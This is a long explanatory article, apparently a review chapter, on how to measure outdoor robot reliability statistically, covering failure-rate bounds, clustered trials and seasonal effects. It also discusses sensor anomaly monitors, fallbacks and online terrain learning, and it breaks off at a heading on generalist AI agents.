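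Ingenuity's flights don't give a reliable failure rate for flying over sand, because the slopes, the settings and the amount of texture differed between flights. Wall reports that the last four flights were over the sandy area, and two of those ended in hard landings. Flights 18 and 19 also involved featureless sand and ended safely, so including them makes it two in six. Dividing the two hard landings by all 72 flights gives about 3 percent.

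Looking only at the 2018 dust storm that ended Opportunity's mission could mislead in the same way. The rover had survived another great dust storm in 2007, when the optical depth reached about 5 and the output of its solar panels fell to 128 watt-hours a day. Someone who knew only about the 2007 storm might have concluded that the rover could survive any dust storm.

Investigators also choose what to examine after they know that something went wrong. Flight 18 landed safely, but in hindsight its warnings look like an early sign of the crash. Measuring how well such warnings predict an accident would require the number of tracked features and the touchdown speed for all 72 flights, including the uneventful ones.

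## What months of operation can prove statistically

Ingenuity's flights over sand were too few and too varied to estimate a failure rate from. Most outdoor records have a milder form of the same problem, because failures are rare and often happen together. A record with no failures is the simplest to analyse.

### A record without failures

Suppose a robot fails on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances on the next. It then completes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that probability is below 5 percent for some value of *p*, a clean record would be surprising, and we can rule that value out. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest failure rate we cannot rule out is roughly

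*p* = 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

The rule also works for distance if failures are equally likely on every kilometre. To show that a robot needs at most one intervention per ten kilometres, a team would have to record 30 km without any, such as 15 repeats of a two-kilometre route. Gridseth and Barfoot's camera robot drove 35.5 km without help in August 2021, which rules out more than about one intervention per 12 km if failures on different kilometres were independent.

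A failure rate estimated from only a few failures is uncertain. Baril and colleagues' lidar robot lost its position three times in 18.8 km, or once per 6.3 km. Again assuming independence, the 95 percent interval runs from once per 2 km to once per 30 km. Success rates from short trials are also uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives intervals for sets of ten trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent, and eight successes with anything from 49 to 94 percent.

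The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

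Estimating a failure rate takes longer than setting an upper limit on it. After *x* failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, however many miles the cars have driven. A margin of 20 percent therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles to reach that margin because deaths would be rarer.

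Waymo's cars had driven 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure. At the 2013 rates, human drivers would have had about 200 reported injuries over that distance but only three deaths. That is enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but even zero deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

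### Runs that share the same weather

Outdoor runs are rarely independent. In the Quebec forest, DROID-SLAM's odometry failed in 5.1 percent of runs, but Boxan and colleagues trace those failures to a single night deployment, so the figure is not the risk of failure on any given outing. Their robot also got stuck in snow mostly during one deployment, in January. Their 35 field days consisted of ten separate days and five working weeks, so on many days the snow was much the same as the day before.

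Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, the share of total variation in the results that lies between groups rather than within them. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* (Littenberg and MacLean, 2006) reports *ρ* for 112 variables among patients of 73 medical practices. The median was only 0.0185, but *ρ* reached 0.288 for whether patients had received a routine blood test on time, which depends heavily on the practice.

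If a team makes *n* runs in groups of *m*, the runs carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The denominator is called the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when they are taught in groups. With *ρ* = 0, every run counts in full. With *ρ* = 1, all runs in a group have the same result, so only the number of groups matters.

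The next table applies the formula to a robot that never fails, with *ρ* = 0.3 within each spell of weather.

| Runs | Spells of weather | Runs per spell | Effective runs | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 105 | 2.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 33 | 9% |

Making ten times as many runs in the same ten spells of weather barely lowers the limit. The effective number of runs here can never exceed 33, the number of spells divided by *ρ*. Spreading the original 200 runs over 50 spells would help far more, but it would keep the team in the field much longer.

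A correlation of 0.3 is high for education, where most values lie between 0 and 0.2, but plausible for robots. If a robot fails on 40 percent of runs in one spell out of ten and on 0.1 percent in the others, *ρ* is about 0.37. A team with no failures cannot estimate *ρ* from its own record, because every group has the same result. It has to assume a value or use one from similar robots that did fail.

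Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with *ρ* = 0.01 and 1,000 observations per group, where the true standard error is 3.3 times the value calculated by assuming independence. A robot can log thousands of position estimates in an afternoon, so treating each as an independent test would make the results look far too certain.

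In the laboratory experiments of *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which treats each trial as independent, an operator resets and randomises the scene before every real-world trial. Outdoor researchers cannot reset the snow, so a closer parallel is *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks in which a robot does one job after another without a reset. Each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so the paper recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between jobs. It also cautions that the usual corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are only a few runs. For an outdoor robot, the equivalent unit might be a snowfall, a thaw or a week of stable weather.

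### One year contains one winter

A robot that works every day from December to March has been through many snowfalls but only one winter. For predicting whether it will get through next winter, the deployment counts as a single trial. The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few trials, so we use the exact bound. After *k* winters without failure, we can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a failure probability above 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). This bound is 95 percent after one winter, 78 percent after two, 45 percent after five and 26 percent after ten.

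These limits are too pessimistic for most practical decisions because they don't account for what engineers know about why robots fail in winter. If failures depend on snow depth, a team can compare its winter with decades of weather records to see how unusual it was. Winters can differ greatly. Boxan and colleagues cite work by Bouchard and colleagues on how a warm winter with little snow affected the snow cover in a boreal forest in eastern Canada. A robot tested only in such a winter might never encounter the high snowbanks that caused failures in several programs in Quebec.

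A calendar year may not provide even one good sample of each season. Boxan and colleagues had to leave spring out of their sensor comparison because they had too few spring recordings.

Running ten robots in the same winter helps if they work in different places, but a mild winter can affect all of them at once. Spreading the same number of field days over several years would sample more winters but give less detail about each one. The robot would also age over that time. Even in a single year, a robot deployed new in autumn is more worn by spring, so a decline in performance could come from either the season or the wear. A second year helps separate the two because the older robot goes through the same seasons again.

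### When the mix of conditions changes

A robot's overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition and how often it fails there:

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Here each *w* is the share of driving in one condition and each *f* is the failure rate in that condition. Take failure rates of 0.1 percent on ordinary ground and 40 percent on featureless ground, roughly those of Perseverance's visual odometry. If 0.2 percent of the driving is on featureless ground, then

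*F* = 0.998 × 0.1% + 0.002 × 40% = 0.18%

If the share of featureless ground rises to 10 percent, then

*F* = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 40% = 4.1%

The overall rate rises from about 0.2 to about 4 percent, more than twentyfold, although the robot performs exactly as well as before on each kind of ground. Moving a robot from a rocky plain to a dune field could cause such an increase, as could the first heavy snowfall of the year.

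Confidence intervals do not cover a change in environment. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states the usual assumption that test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as the environments where the robot will work. A very long record from a rocky plain therefore gives a precise estimate only for rocky plains.

Separate failure rates for each condition are more useful than one average because a buyer can apply them to the conditions at a new site. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* similarly adjusts mean time to failure for the effect of operating conditions on the failure rate. But the categories have to be narrow enough. A single failure rate for "40 cm of snow" would have combined the firm November snow in Quebec with the wet April snow in which the robot's wheels spun.

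Measuring these separate rates usually requires deliberate testing in bad conditions. If featureless ground makes up 0.2 percent of driving and the robot fails on 40 percent of trials there, 1,000 ordinary trials will include about two on such ground, and there is a 36 percent chance that neither will fail. A team that deliberately runs 100 trials there can expect about 40 failures, which is enough for a fair estimate. When calculating the overall failure rate, the team then has to weight those trials by how often featureless ground occurs in ordinary driving, or the robot will look much worse than it is.

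Conditions that never appeared in the record are harder to deal with, because the 3/*n* rule limits how common they can be but not how badly the robot would do in them. A kind of weather that was absent from 300 independent days could still occur on 1 percent of days. If it always stopped the robot, it would add one percentage point to the failure rate, several times the 0.18 percent in the example above.

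### How a record can flatter a robot

Even a long record in the right conditions can be misleading if people leave out the worst parts. Suppose two programs each make 100 runs, 80 of them easy and 20 hard. Both have an error of 2 percent on the easy runs. On the hard runs, one finishes with an error of 12 percent while the other crashes. If failed runs are excluded, the program that crashed averages 2 percent and the one that finished averages 4 percent, so the less dependable program looks twice as accurate. De Silva and colleagues created a similar effect by excluding the times their robot left its crop row. Boxan and colleagues say it is difficult to choose the best program without a measure that combines error and failure, and they ask other field researchers to state failure rates explicitly.

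Human intervention can make a robot's record look better than its unaided performance. When someone frees a stuck robot and puts it back on easier ground, the distance it then covers counts in its favour. Suppose a one-kilometre route has an impassable snowbank after 200 metres. A robot that would have stopped there on its own can cover nearly the whole kilometre with one intervention. Ending a trial early can also improve the record, as with the abandoned Quebec repeat that still scored 84.1 percent. In cars, trained drivers often take over before anything has gone wrong. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers then analyse what the car would have done by itself, so the failure count depends partly on that analysis.

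Operators can also keep a robot away from conditions it handles badly. If 10 percent of the requested work is on featureless ground and the operator declines all of it, the failure rate in the example falls from 4.1 to 0.1 percent. This may be a sensible way to run the robot, and mines do much the same when they park trucks in heavy rain. But the robot has done only 90 percent of the requested work, so the record should include declined jobs as well as failures.

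Software updates also make a long record harder to interpret. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 km without a failure, using ten software versions for 1,000 km each. The 3/*n* rule gives at most one failure per 3,333 km if all the distance counts, but only one per 333 km for the current version alone. The right figure is probably between the two, since most of the code may not have changed. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the update altered, and even a small change can matter. The new settings that protected Perseverance's steering motors, for example, later caused electrical faults on easy ground. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines controlled by AI, therefore lists model and code versions among the details that researchers need to document, along with failures and test conditions.

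### Measures of reliability

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years. The robots failed every eight hours on average and were available for use less than half the time. Among the field robots, the vehicle itself caused 42 percent of failures and the control system 29 percent.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot used in military work or urban search and rescue. The mean time between failures ranged from six to 20 hours, and one study recorded 35 failures in 32 days. Common causes included platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions and poor wireless links. Many of these robots depended on a remote operator, so the figures are poor evidence about modern navigation software. They do show how much results depend on the definition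 of failure, since *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) attributes the range of six to 20 hours to different criteria for what counts as one.

If a robot's failure rate is constant, its chance of working for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time between failures. A robot with a mean of eight hours between failures would therefore complete an eight-hour shift without a failure only 37 percent of the time.

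Time between failures doesn't measure what happens after a failure. In an invented example, two robots drive at 2 km/h. Robot A often fails but backs up and recovers by itself, while Robot B rarely fails but needs a crew to fetch and repair it each time.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Recovery time | 3 minutes | 48 hours |
| Interventions per 100 km | 0 | 1 |
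| Ten-hour missions completed without help | nearly all | 82% |
| Share of time available | 99% | 51% |

Robot B runs ten times as long between failures as Robot A but is worse on every other measure. A forestry company with no staff nearby should choose A. B might be safer on a cliff path, where even a brief failure could cause a fall.

Interventions per kilometre are a good guide to how much labour a robot needs, although they also depend on how cautious its supervisors are. Per-hour rates can make a slow robot look good, because a robot that fails equally often per kilometre will go twice as long between failures at half the speed. The share of missions completed is closest to what a customer wants to know, but it is only meaningful if the mission length is also reported. A robot that needs help on average once per ten kilometres would finish 82 percent of two-kilometre missions without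 help, but only 37 percent of ten-kilometre ones.

Recovery times are best reported as a full distribution, since an average can hide a few very long stoppages. In two sets of failure records, Carlson found that people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. The remaining third probably accounted for much of the lost time. Recovery can also be measured only after a failure, so robots that rarely fail provide little evidence about it.

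### Comparing two systems with fewer trials

Newer statistical work mostly addresses the narrower question of whether one robot or control program is better than another. Most of it concerns robot arms in laboratories, but the numbers apply more widely. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 independent trials of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 60 percent success rate and a 70 percent one. Researchers usually run between 10 and 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, gives an example with 20 trials per system. One system's success rate is 18 percentage points higher, but there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that it is the worse of the two.

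With 20 runs in each spell of weather and *ρ* = 0.3, clustering raises the requirement from 356 trials to about 2,400. Testing both systems in the same weather avoids much of this increase, because a storm then affects both. Navigation programs can even be tested on the same recordings, as the nine in Quebec were.

Another way to save trials is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every trial and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a method called N-SCORE that allows continual checking. Each trial receives a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of a task completed. The test works on pairs of trials, one from each system:

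1. The evidence that the new system is better starts at 1.
2. Before each pair, the software chooses a weight *ξ* between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. After the pair, it multiplies the evidence by 1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀), where *r*₁ is the new system's score and *r*₀ is the old one's.
4. If the evidence reaches 20, the team can stop and conclude that the new system is better.

If the new system is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the new system always completes 90 percent of a route and the old one 50 percent, a constant weight of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 1.2 with each pair, so it passes 20 after 17 pairs.

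Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on data from more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in simulation. It needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50 percent fewer than the best sequential tests that record only success or failure. Part of the reduction comes from the graded scores, which distinguish a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved. But this distinction may not matter for unattended work, because a robot that stops 50 metres from home still needs someone to fetch it.

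N-SCORE also assumes that the trials are independent, so an outdoor team could not enter every run as a separate trial. It could instead average each system's scores over a spell of weather and enter one pair of averages per spell. Each pair can at most double the evidence, so if a whole winter counted as one pair, the test would need at least five winters, even if the new robot always succeeded completely and the old one always failed completely.

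## Experiments on detecting and adapting to unfamiliar conditions

A robot will eventually meet new conditions, for which its record contains no failure rate. Many researchers therefore try to have the robot detect unfamiliar conditions as it works, so that it can switch to a simpler way of navigating, stop, or learn from what happens next. The component that detects them, called a runtime monitor, checks whether the robot's inputs or outputs are still reliable.

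### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should assess whether the whole robot can still do its job, and that checking whether one input looks unusual is only a first step. They imagine a delivery drone whose vision model fails to detect a bird of an unfamiliar breed. If the bird is far away, the mistake will probably do no harm, whereas failing to detect a nearby tree could cause a crash. A monitor that reacted to every unfamiliar bird would repeatedly land the drone unnecessarily.

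Dangerous conditions can also look ordinary. Summerland Trail on Mars resembled slopes that rovers had already crossed, but its soil was much looser. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a similar problem on Earth. The team analysed 67 runs from April and May. In 20 of them, the robot's wheels slipped beyond recovery on dry gravel, in tight corners or on descents that tilted sideways. In another 14, the robot hit roots, thin trunks and other obstacles too narrow to appear in its terrain scan. Gravel and roots are common on trails, so a monitor that flagged only unusual images would probably have missed many of these failures.

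*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used several detectors of unusual inputs to predict when a robot arm would fail at its task. The detectors' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly identified, ranged from about 0.54 to 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Laboratory results for robot arms are weak evidence about robots in forests, but they fit the argument that unfamiliarity and failure are only loosely related.

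### How runtime monitors work

The most direct kind of monitor measures how far an input is from the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar numbers. The software then compares the features *z* of a new image with those of familiar ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D* = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

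where *μ* is the average of the familiar features and Σ describes how much they vary. If one feature usually varies by 2 units and another by 10, a difference of 10 units is five standard deviations in the first but only one in the second. Some common weather is far from the usual training data. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, mention that only one of the 328,000 pictures in COCO, a widely used image collection, shows fog.

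*Wild Visual Navigation* (2024) uses a related method on a walking robot. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct the features of ground the robot has walked on, and it reconstructs unfamiliar ground badly. Once the reconstruction error *L* rises above its average *μ* for familiar ground, the robot's confidence falls as

*c* = exp[−(*L* − *μ*)² / (2*k*²*σ*²)]

where *σ* is the spread of errors on familiar ground and engineers choose *k*. With *k* = 2, confidence drops to one half when the error is about 2.4 standard deviations above average. With *k* = 3, it takes about 3.5, so the robot accepts stranger ground.

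Another approach is to train several models for the same task from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. If five models put the edge of a path between 1.9 and 2.1 metres away, the robot can use the average, but not if their estimates range from 0.8 to 3.4 metres. Models trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, just as Perseverance's two identical calculations could both match its images to the wrong place.

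Physical checks compare sensors that ought to agree. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover a metre but visual odometry measures 20 cm, either the wheels are slipping or the visual estimate is wrong. This check needs no training data, so it works on unfamiliar ground. However, a third sensor is often needed to tell which of the two is wrong, and the check can detect slippery ground only once the robot is on it.

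Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, trained a monitor on failures. Their network uses the camera image, the lidar scan and the controller's planned path to predict the probability of failure at each of the next ten steps, about two metres ahead. The data came from 4.1 km of driving in corn in September and October 2020, with human takeovers marking the failures. Because it uses the robot's plan as well as its surroundings, this monitor is closer to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. However, it learns only from kinds of failure that have already happened, while a distance measure needs no examples of failure.

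Each of these monitors produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the robot reacts. One way is to score 99 images from familiar conditions, none of them used in training, rank the scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. Another image from the same conditions then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. At that rate, a robot that checks ten images per second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it helps to react only when a warning persists.

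The 5 percent limit applies only to familiar conditions, so it can't be used to predict how many dangers the monitor will miss in unfamiliar ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that it is hard to keep confidence measures accurate once conditions change.

### Missed warnings and needless stops

Suppose a robot drives 100 km, divided into 10,000 stretches of ten metres, and one stretch in 1,000 is dangerous. The table uses invented rates to show what the same monitor might do at three thresholds.

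| Threshold | Dangers caught | False alarm rate | Dangers missed | Needless stops | Share of stops that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 41% |

At the medium threshold, 11 out of 12 stops are needless, even though the monitor correctly identifies 99 percent of safe ground. The best threshold depends on how much time is lost to each kind of mistake. If a needless stop takes five minutes of someone's time and a missed danger takes ten hours, the medium threshold loses the least time, about 18 hours in total, compared with 43 for the low threshold and 31 for the high one. If a missed danger takes 100 hours because it wrecks the robot, the low threshold loses the least time.

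The proportion of needless stops also depends on the season. If one stretch in 20 is dangerous in January, the medium threshold would produce 450 necessary stops and 95 needless ones, so most stops would now be justified. It would also miss 50 dangers. These figures optimistically assume that the monitor is as accurate in snow as in summer.

*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) points out that frequent false alarms also overload operators and lower their trust in the robot. The usual remedy is to raise the alarm threshold, but this can hide real alarms. In crop fields, the common cause of false alarms is a leaf briefly covering a sensor. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) reduces these false alarms by training the monitor to detect when its sensors are blocked and to rely on observations from just before the blockage.

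### Falling back to a simpler sensor or a stop

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0*, describe software that adapts by relying less on a sensor as its measurements get worse. It rates the camera and the lidar separately for each direction of travel. In a long bare corridor, where lidar measures forward motion badly, the software estimates forward motion mostly from the camera. If a sensor's contribution stays below 10 percent for more than two to four seconds, the software switches that sensor off.

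When the camera and lidar both fail, a neural network estimates motion from the inertial unit alone. The network learned typical robot motion from more than 100 hours of recordings. While the camera and lidar still work, it trains on their motion estimates, which lets it adapt to a new vehicle. In one test, a network trained on a small ground robot adapted to a full-size all-terrain vehicle after 45 seconds of driving in clear air.

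Zhao and colleagues then had a person drive figures of eight in and out of dense smoke. The software switched to the inertial estimate in the smoke and back to lidar outside it, and they report that its position estimates stayed reliable although the smoke filled its map with noise. In another test, a walking robot covered 2,966 metres in 46 minutes, indoors and outdoors, through 13 kinds of difficult conditions, including darkness, smoke and lens flare, and its estimated position was 20 cm off at the end. The system depends heavily on accurate calibration and timing between sensors, and the inertial network performs poorly on motion very unlike its training data.

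The Quebec recordings also support falling back on simple sensors. On 10 March, the day with the deepest snow, Boxan and colleagues found that wheels and an inertial unit gave a more accurate estimate than every other method they tried except one using lidar. But simple sensors can also be inaccurate in some conditions. *Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) describes tests in which the robot slipped on a plastic sack, dragged a tether, or was kicked hard enough to lift all its wheels. Its position error was between 0.64 and 1.44 metres without lidar, and between 0.06 and 0.22 metres with it.

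Staged failures can make a fallback look better than it is. In *KILVO* (2026), researchers cut off a humanoid robot's camera and lidar data one after the other during a run of just over nine minutes, and the robot continued using leg-movement and inertial data. It is easy to detect when a data stream stops, but snow is harder to detect because the camera keeps sending images, and the software may keep producing estimates from them.

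A walking robot also has to be able to walk when it can't use its camera to place its feet. In *PROOF* (2026), the robot practises this during training. Its network estimates the shape of the ground from depth images and how uncertain that estimate is. When the uncertainty is too high, the software blocks the visual information and the robot walks using what it senses through its legs.

Other robots ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a ground robot requests a view from a drone when its own map is too uncertain. Over three trials, it drove about 2 km through bushes and dense grass and made 19 requests, about one every 100 metres. Vegetation was a major source of uncertainty, and a person still had to intervene sometimes. The robot in *InFeR* (2025) first tries to recover by itself. It checks whether the unfamiliar part of the image is on the left, in the centre or on the right,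 then turns or retraces its path. If several attempts fail, it stops and calls a person.

Stopping isn't always safe. Emergency braking made haul trucks slide on wet ramps, and Ingenuity could not stop in mid-air. Sinha and colleagues make the same point about a drone that lands on a busy road because its vision has failed. They want engineers to design the monitor and the fallback together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes one such design by Musau and colleagues, in which software calculates the states the machine could soon reach and gives control to a safety controller if any might be dangerous. This works only as well as the software's model of how the machine moves. A model based on dry ground would greatly underestimate stopping distances on ice.

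### Learning which ground is passable

A robot can also use unfamiliar ground as training data. It drives over a patch, measures how difficult the patch was to cross, finds it in images taken on the way there, and labels those images with the result. Next time, it can judge similar ground before reaching it.

The robot in *Wild Visual Navigation* compares the speed its controller commanded with the speed it achieved. It treats ground it has not walked on as impassable, but gives this label less weight the more the ground resembles places it has crossed. After a person steered it through dirt and grass in a wood for two minutes, the robot reached all eight goals among the trees.

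In a park in Oxford, the team taught the same system a footpath in under two minutes, switched learning off and let the robot follow the path in three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km. People adjusted its heading at some junctions. For the first and third runs, the team allowed the software to accept at most 15 percent of unfamiliar-looking areas as passable. For the second, they raised the limit to 30 percent and increased *k* from 2 to 3. During that run, the robot headed for patches of mud that resembled the path, and a person had to correct it.

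*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that kept learning while an all-terrain vehicle drove itself. Accelerometers and suspension sensors measured the roughness of the ground. At first the system rated grass as worse than it was, but within ten seconds of driving on it, the system distinguished smooth vegetation from rough. The vehicle drove five laps of an off-road course with each system, and a safety driver intervened to prevent damage.

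| System | Interventions in five laps | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ground only | 23 | 4.7 m/s |
| GANav, which classifies terrain in images | 22 | 3.6 m/s |
| HDIF, which predicts roughness from earlier training | 19 | 4.0 m/s |
| Velociraptor, trained in advance on human driving | 4 | 4.8 m/s |
| SALON, low roughness limit | 3 | 3.6 m/s |
| SALON, higher roughness limit | 4 | 4.4 m/s |

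SALON needed far fewer interventions than the first three systems, but the difference from Velociraptor is too small to mean much, and Velociraptor was faster. SALON's main advantage is that it performed about as well as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data. With the low roughness limit, all three interventions came in the first two laps. This is consistent with the vehicle learning, although three events could easily fall that way by chance.

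Because SALON cannot learn about trees by hitting them, a person clicks on one tree in an earlier image, and the system treats everything similar as an obstacle. It also avoids anything that differs greatly from every kind of terrain it has learned, which helped it detect a shattered television in the bushes.

### Forgetting earlier terrain

A model that trains only on recent images can lose what it learned before, so a robot that adapts to summer may have to relearn snow. A common remedy is replay, which mixes a small store of old examples into each round of training. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) tests replay with 50,000 images that a walking robot and a wheeled one collected over four months. Its system, COTRATE, learned 11 types of terrain one after another and kept 200 image features,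 chosen to be as different as possible.

Replay raised the overlap between COTRATE's predicted terrain map and a map labelled by people from 10 percent to 37 percent. Storing 2,000 features in memory instead of 200 lowered the predicted map's score.

The team then compared the routes that a planner chose at three other outdoor sites, using 50 starting positions for each test. They estimated each route's effort from its length and the average motor current that each type of ground had required earlier. COTRATE had the lowest average at every site. For the walking robot, it averaged 3.28 at one site, compared with 3.87 for the next-best method. At another site, the averages were 7.02 and 7.12, a difference well within the variation between trials.

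Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, test each update before applying it. A copy of the model trains in the background and replaces the working model only if it does better on held-out recent data and raises the error score on old data by no more than 0.15 percent. Over five repetitions of one recording, the robot accepted 53 of 80 copies. The test on old data blocked 24, and the test on recent data blocked three.

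Performance on old data deteriorated by 0.61 percent with this safeguard and 0.79 percent with replay alone. Bricarello and colleagues correctly report this as a 23.1 percent reduction, but the difference is less than a fifth of a percentage point. The robot walked only on a laboratory floor, artificial grass and foam. Small losses could accumulate over months because the safeguard compares each candidate with the current model instead of the original. If 1,000 updates each used the full 0.15 percent allowance, a positive error score would grow to about 4.5 times its original value. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well would prevent this.

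### Wrong labels and outdated tests

When a robot labels its own training data, the labels can be wrong from the start. Yan and colleagues warn that online learning, in which a robot trains itself as it works, is sensitive to mistakes in its earliest examples. One of their systems, which learned to recognise people in lidar scans, needed a human to provide at least one example before it could begin.

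The signal used to produce the labels also matters. When Hindel and colleagues replaced COTRATE's measure of difficulty with vibration or loss of traction, the estimated effort of the walking robot's routes at one site roughly doubled, because neither signal closely tracks the robot's energy use. A label can also be right for one robot and wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that labels brush passable because it can crush it, which would mislead a smaller robot that cannot. Hindel and colleagues saw this in a forest, where the wheeled robot rolled over low branches that trapped the walking robot's legs. Further training on the other robot's forest data corrected the transferred model.

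Mistakes that make a robot too cautious may last longest. If a robot wrongly rates grass as impassable and always drives around it, the robot never collects the evidence that would correct the rating. Sinha and colleagues suggest that robots reduce distribution shift by avoiding places and manoeuvres for which they have little data. This protects the robot but limits what it can learn, so someone has to decide when an experiment is worth the risk.

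Learning during deployment also makes earlier test results less relevant, as any software update can. Switching learning off after a short training session, as in the Oxford park, avoids this problem but stops the robot from adapting further. Engineers can instead collect data in the field, retrain between deployments and test each new version. Sinha and colleagues caution that saving data only after a failure would leave too little to learn from, since a mature robot rarely fails even when its components often make mistakes.

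Researchers can also test the whole learning procedure instead of a single model. The result then depends on what the robot encounters and in which order, as *Physical AI* notes about measures of forgetting. Hindel and colleagues checked this by training the walking robot's model on the terrains in forward and reverse order. Two rival methods fluctuated strongly in both orders, probably because they had to relearn grass whenever a new type appeared.

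### Short trials at many sites

Few of these methods have run outdoors for months.

| Work | Field evidence | Learning during the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Wild Visual Navigation* | Three park runs, 2.45 km in total | Switched off |
| Sivaprakasam and colleagues | Five laps per setting | On |
| Hindel and colleagues | Images from four months, routes at three sites | Before the route tests |
| *When to Ask for Help* | Three trials, about 2 km in total | None |
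| Zhao and colleagues | 200 km and 800 hours over six years | About a minute in the adaptation tests |

Zhao and colleagues have by far the longest record, 800 hours over six years, but that averages only about two and a half hours a week across flying, wheeled, walking and handheld systems. The 100-day experiment by MacTavish and colleagues, whose robot stored new images on every drive, is still the closest to a seasonal test of adaptation. *Physical AI* reports that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and warns that a robot that is reliable over one length of time may not be reliable over another.

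Many short trials are sometimes better than one long one. Repeated runs in the same place and weather add little new information, so ten days at ten sites can cover more kinds of ground than ten days at one. A team that travels can test on snow, mud and dry gravel within a few weeks. Variety also helps in training. Zhao and colleagues found that an inertial network trained on several kinds of robot had up to 54 percent less position error on a handheld recording than one trained only on handheld data.

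This reply works well for monitors and fallbacks, which mostly have to handle current conditions. It is weaker for systems that keep learning, because forgetting and wrong labels can build up over hundreds of updates, and restarting the system at each site would hide them. Teams could test part of this without a year in the field by feeding the Quebec recordings to a learning system in date order, from one November to the next, and then checking how well it still handles the first winter.

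## Evaluating generalist AI agents in open environments

The learning systems in those trials each had a narrow job, such as judging which ground a robot could cross. A generalist agent is an AI system meant to carry out many kinds of task in settings not fixed in advance, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen or running a shop. Developers build many of these agents on large language models, which can use software tools and control a robot by writing code. Most tests of these agents on robots last minutes. The months-long trials took place in shops and a café, where the agents managed the business and people did the physical work.

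### Robots in new rooms

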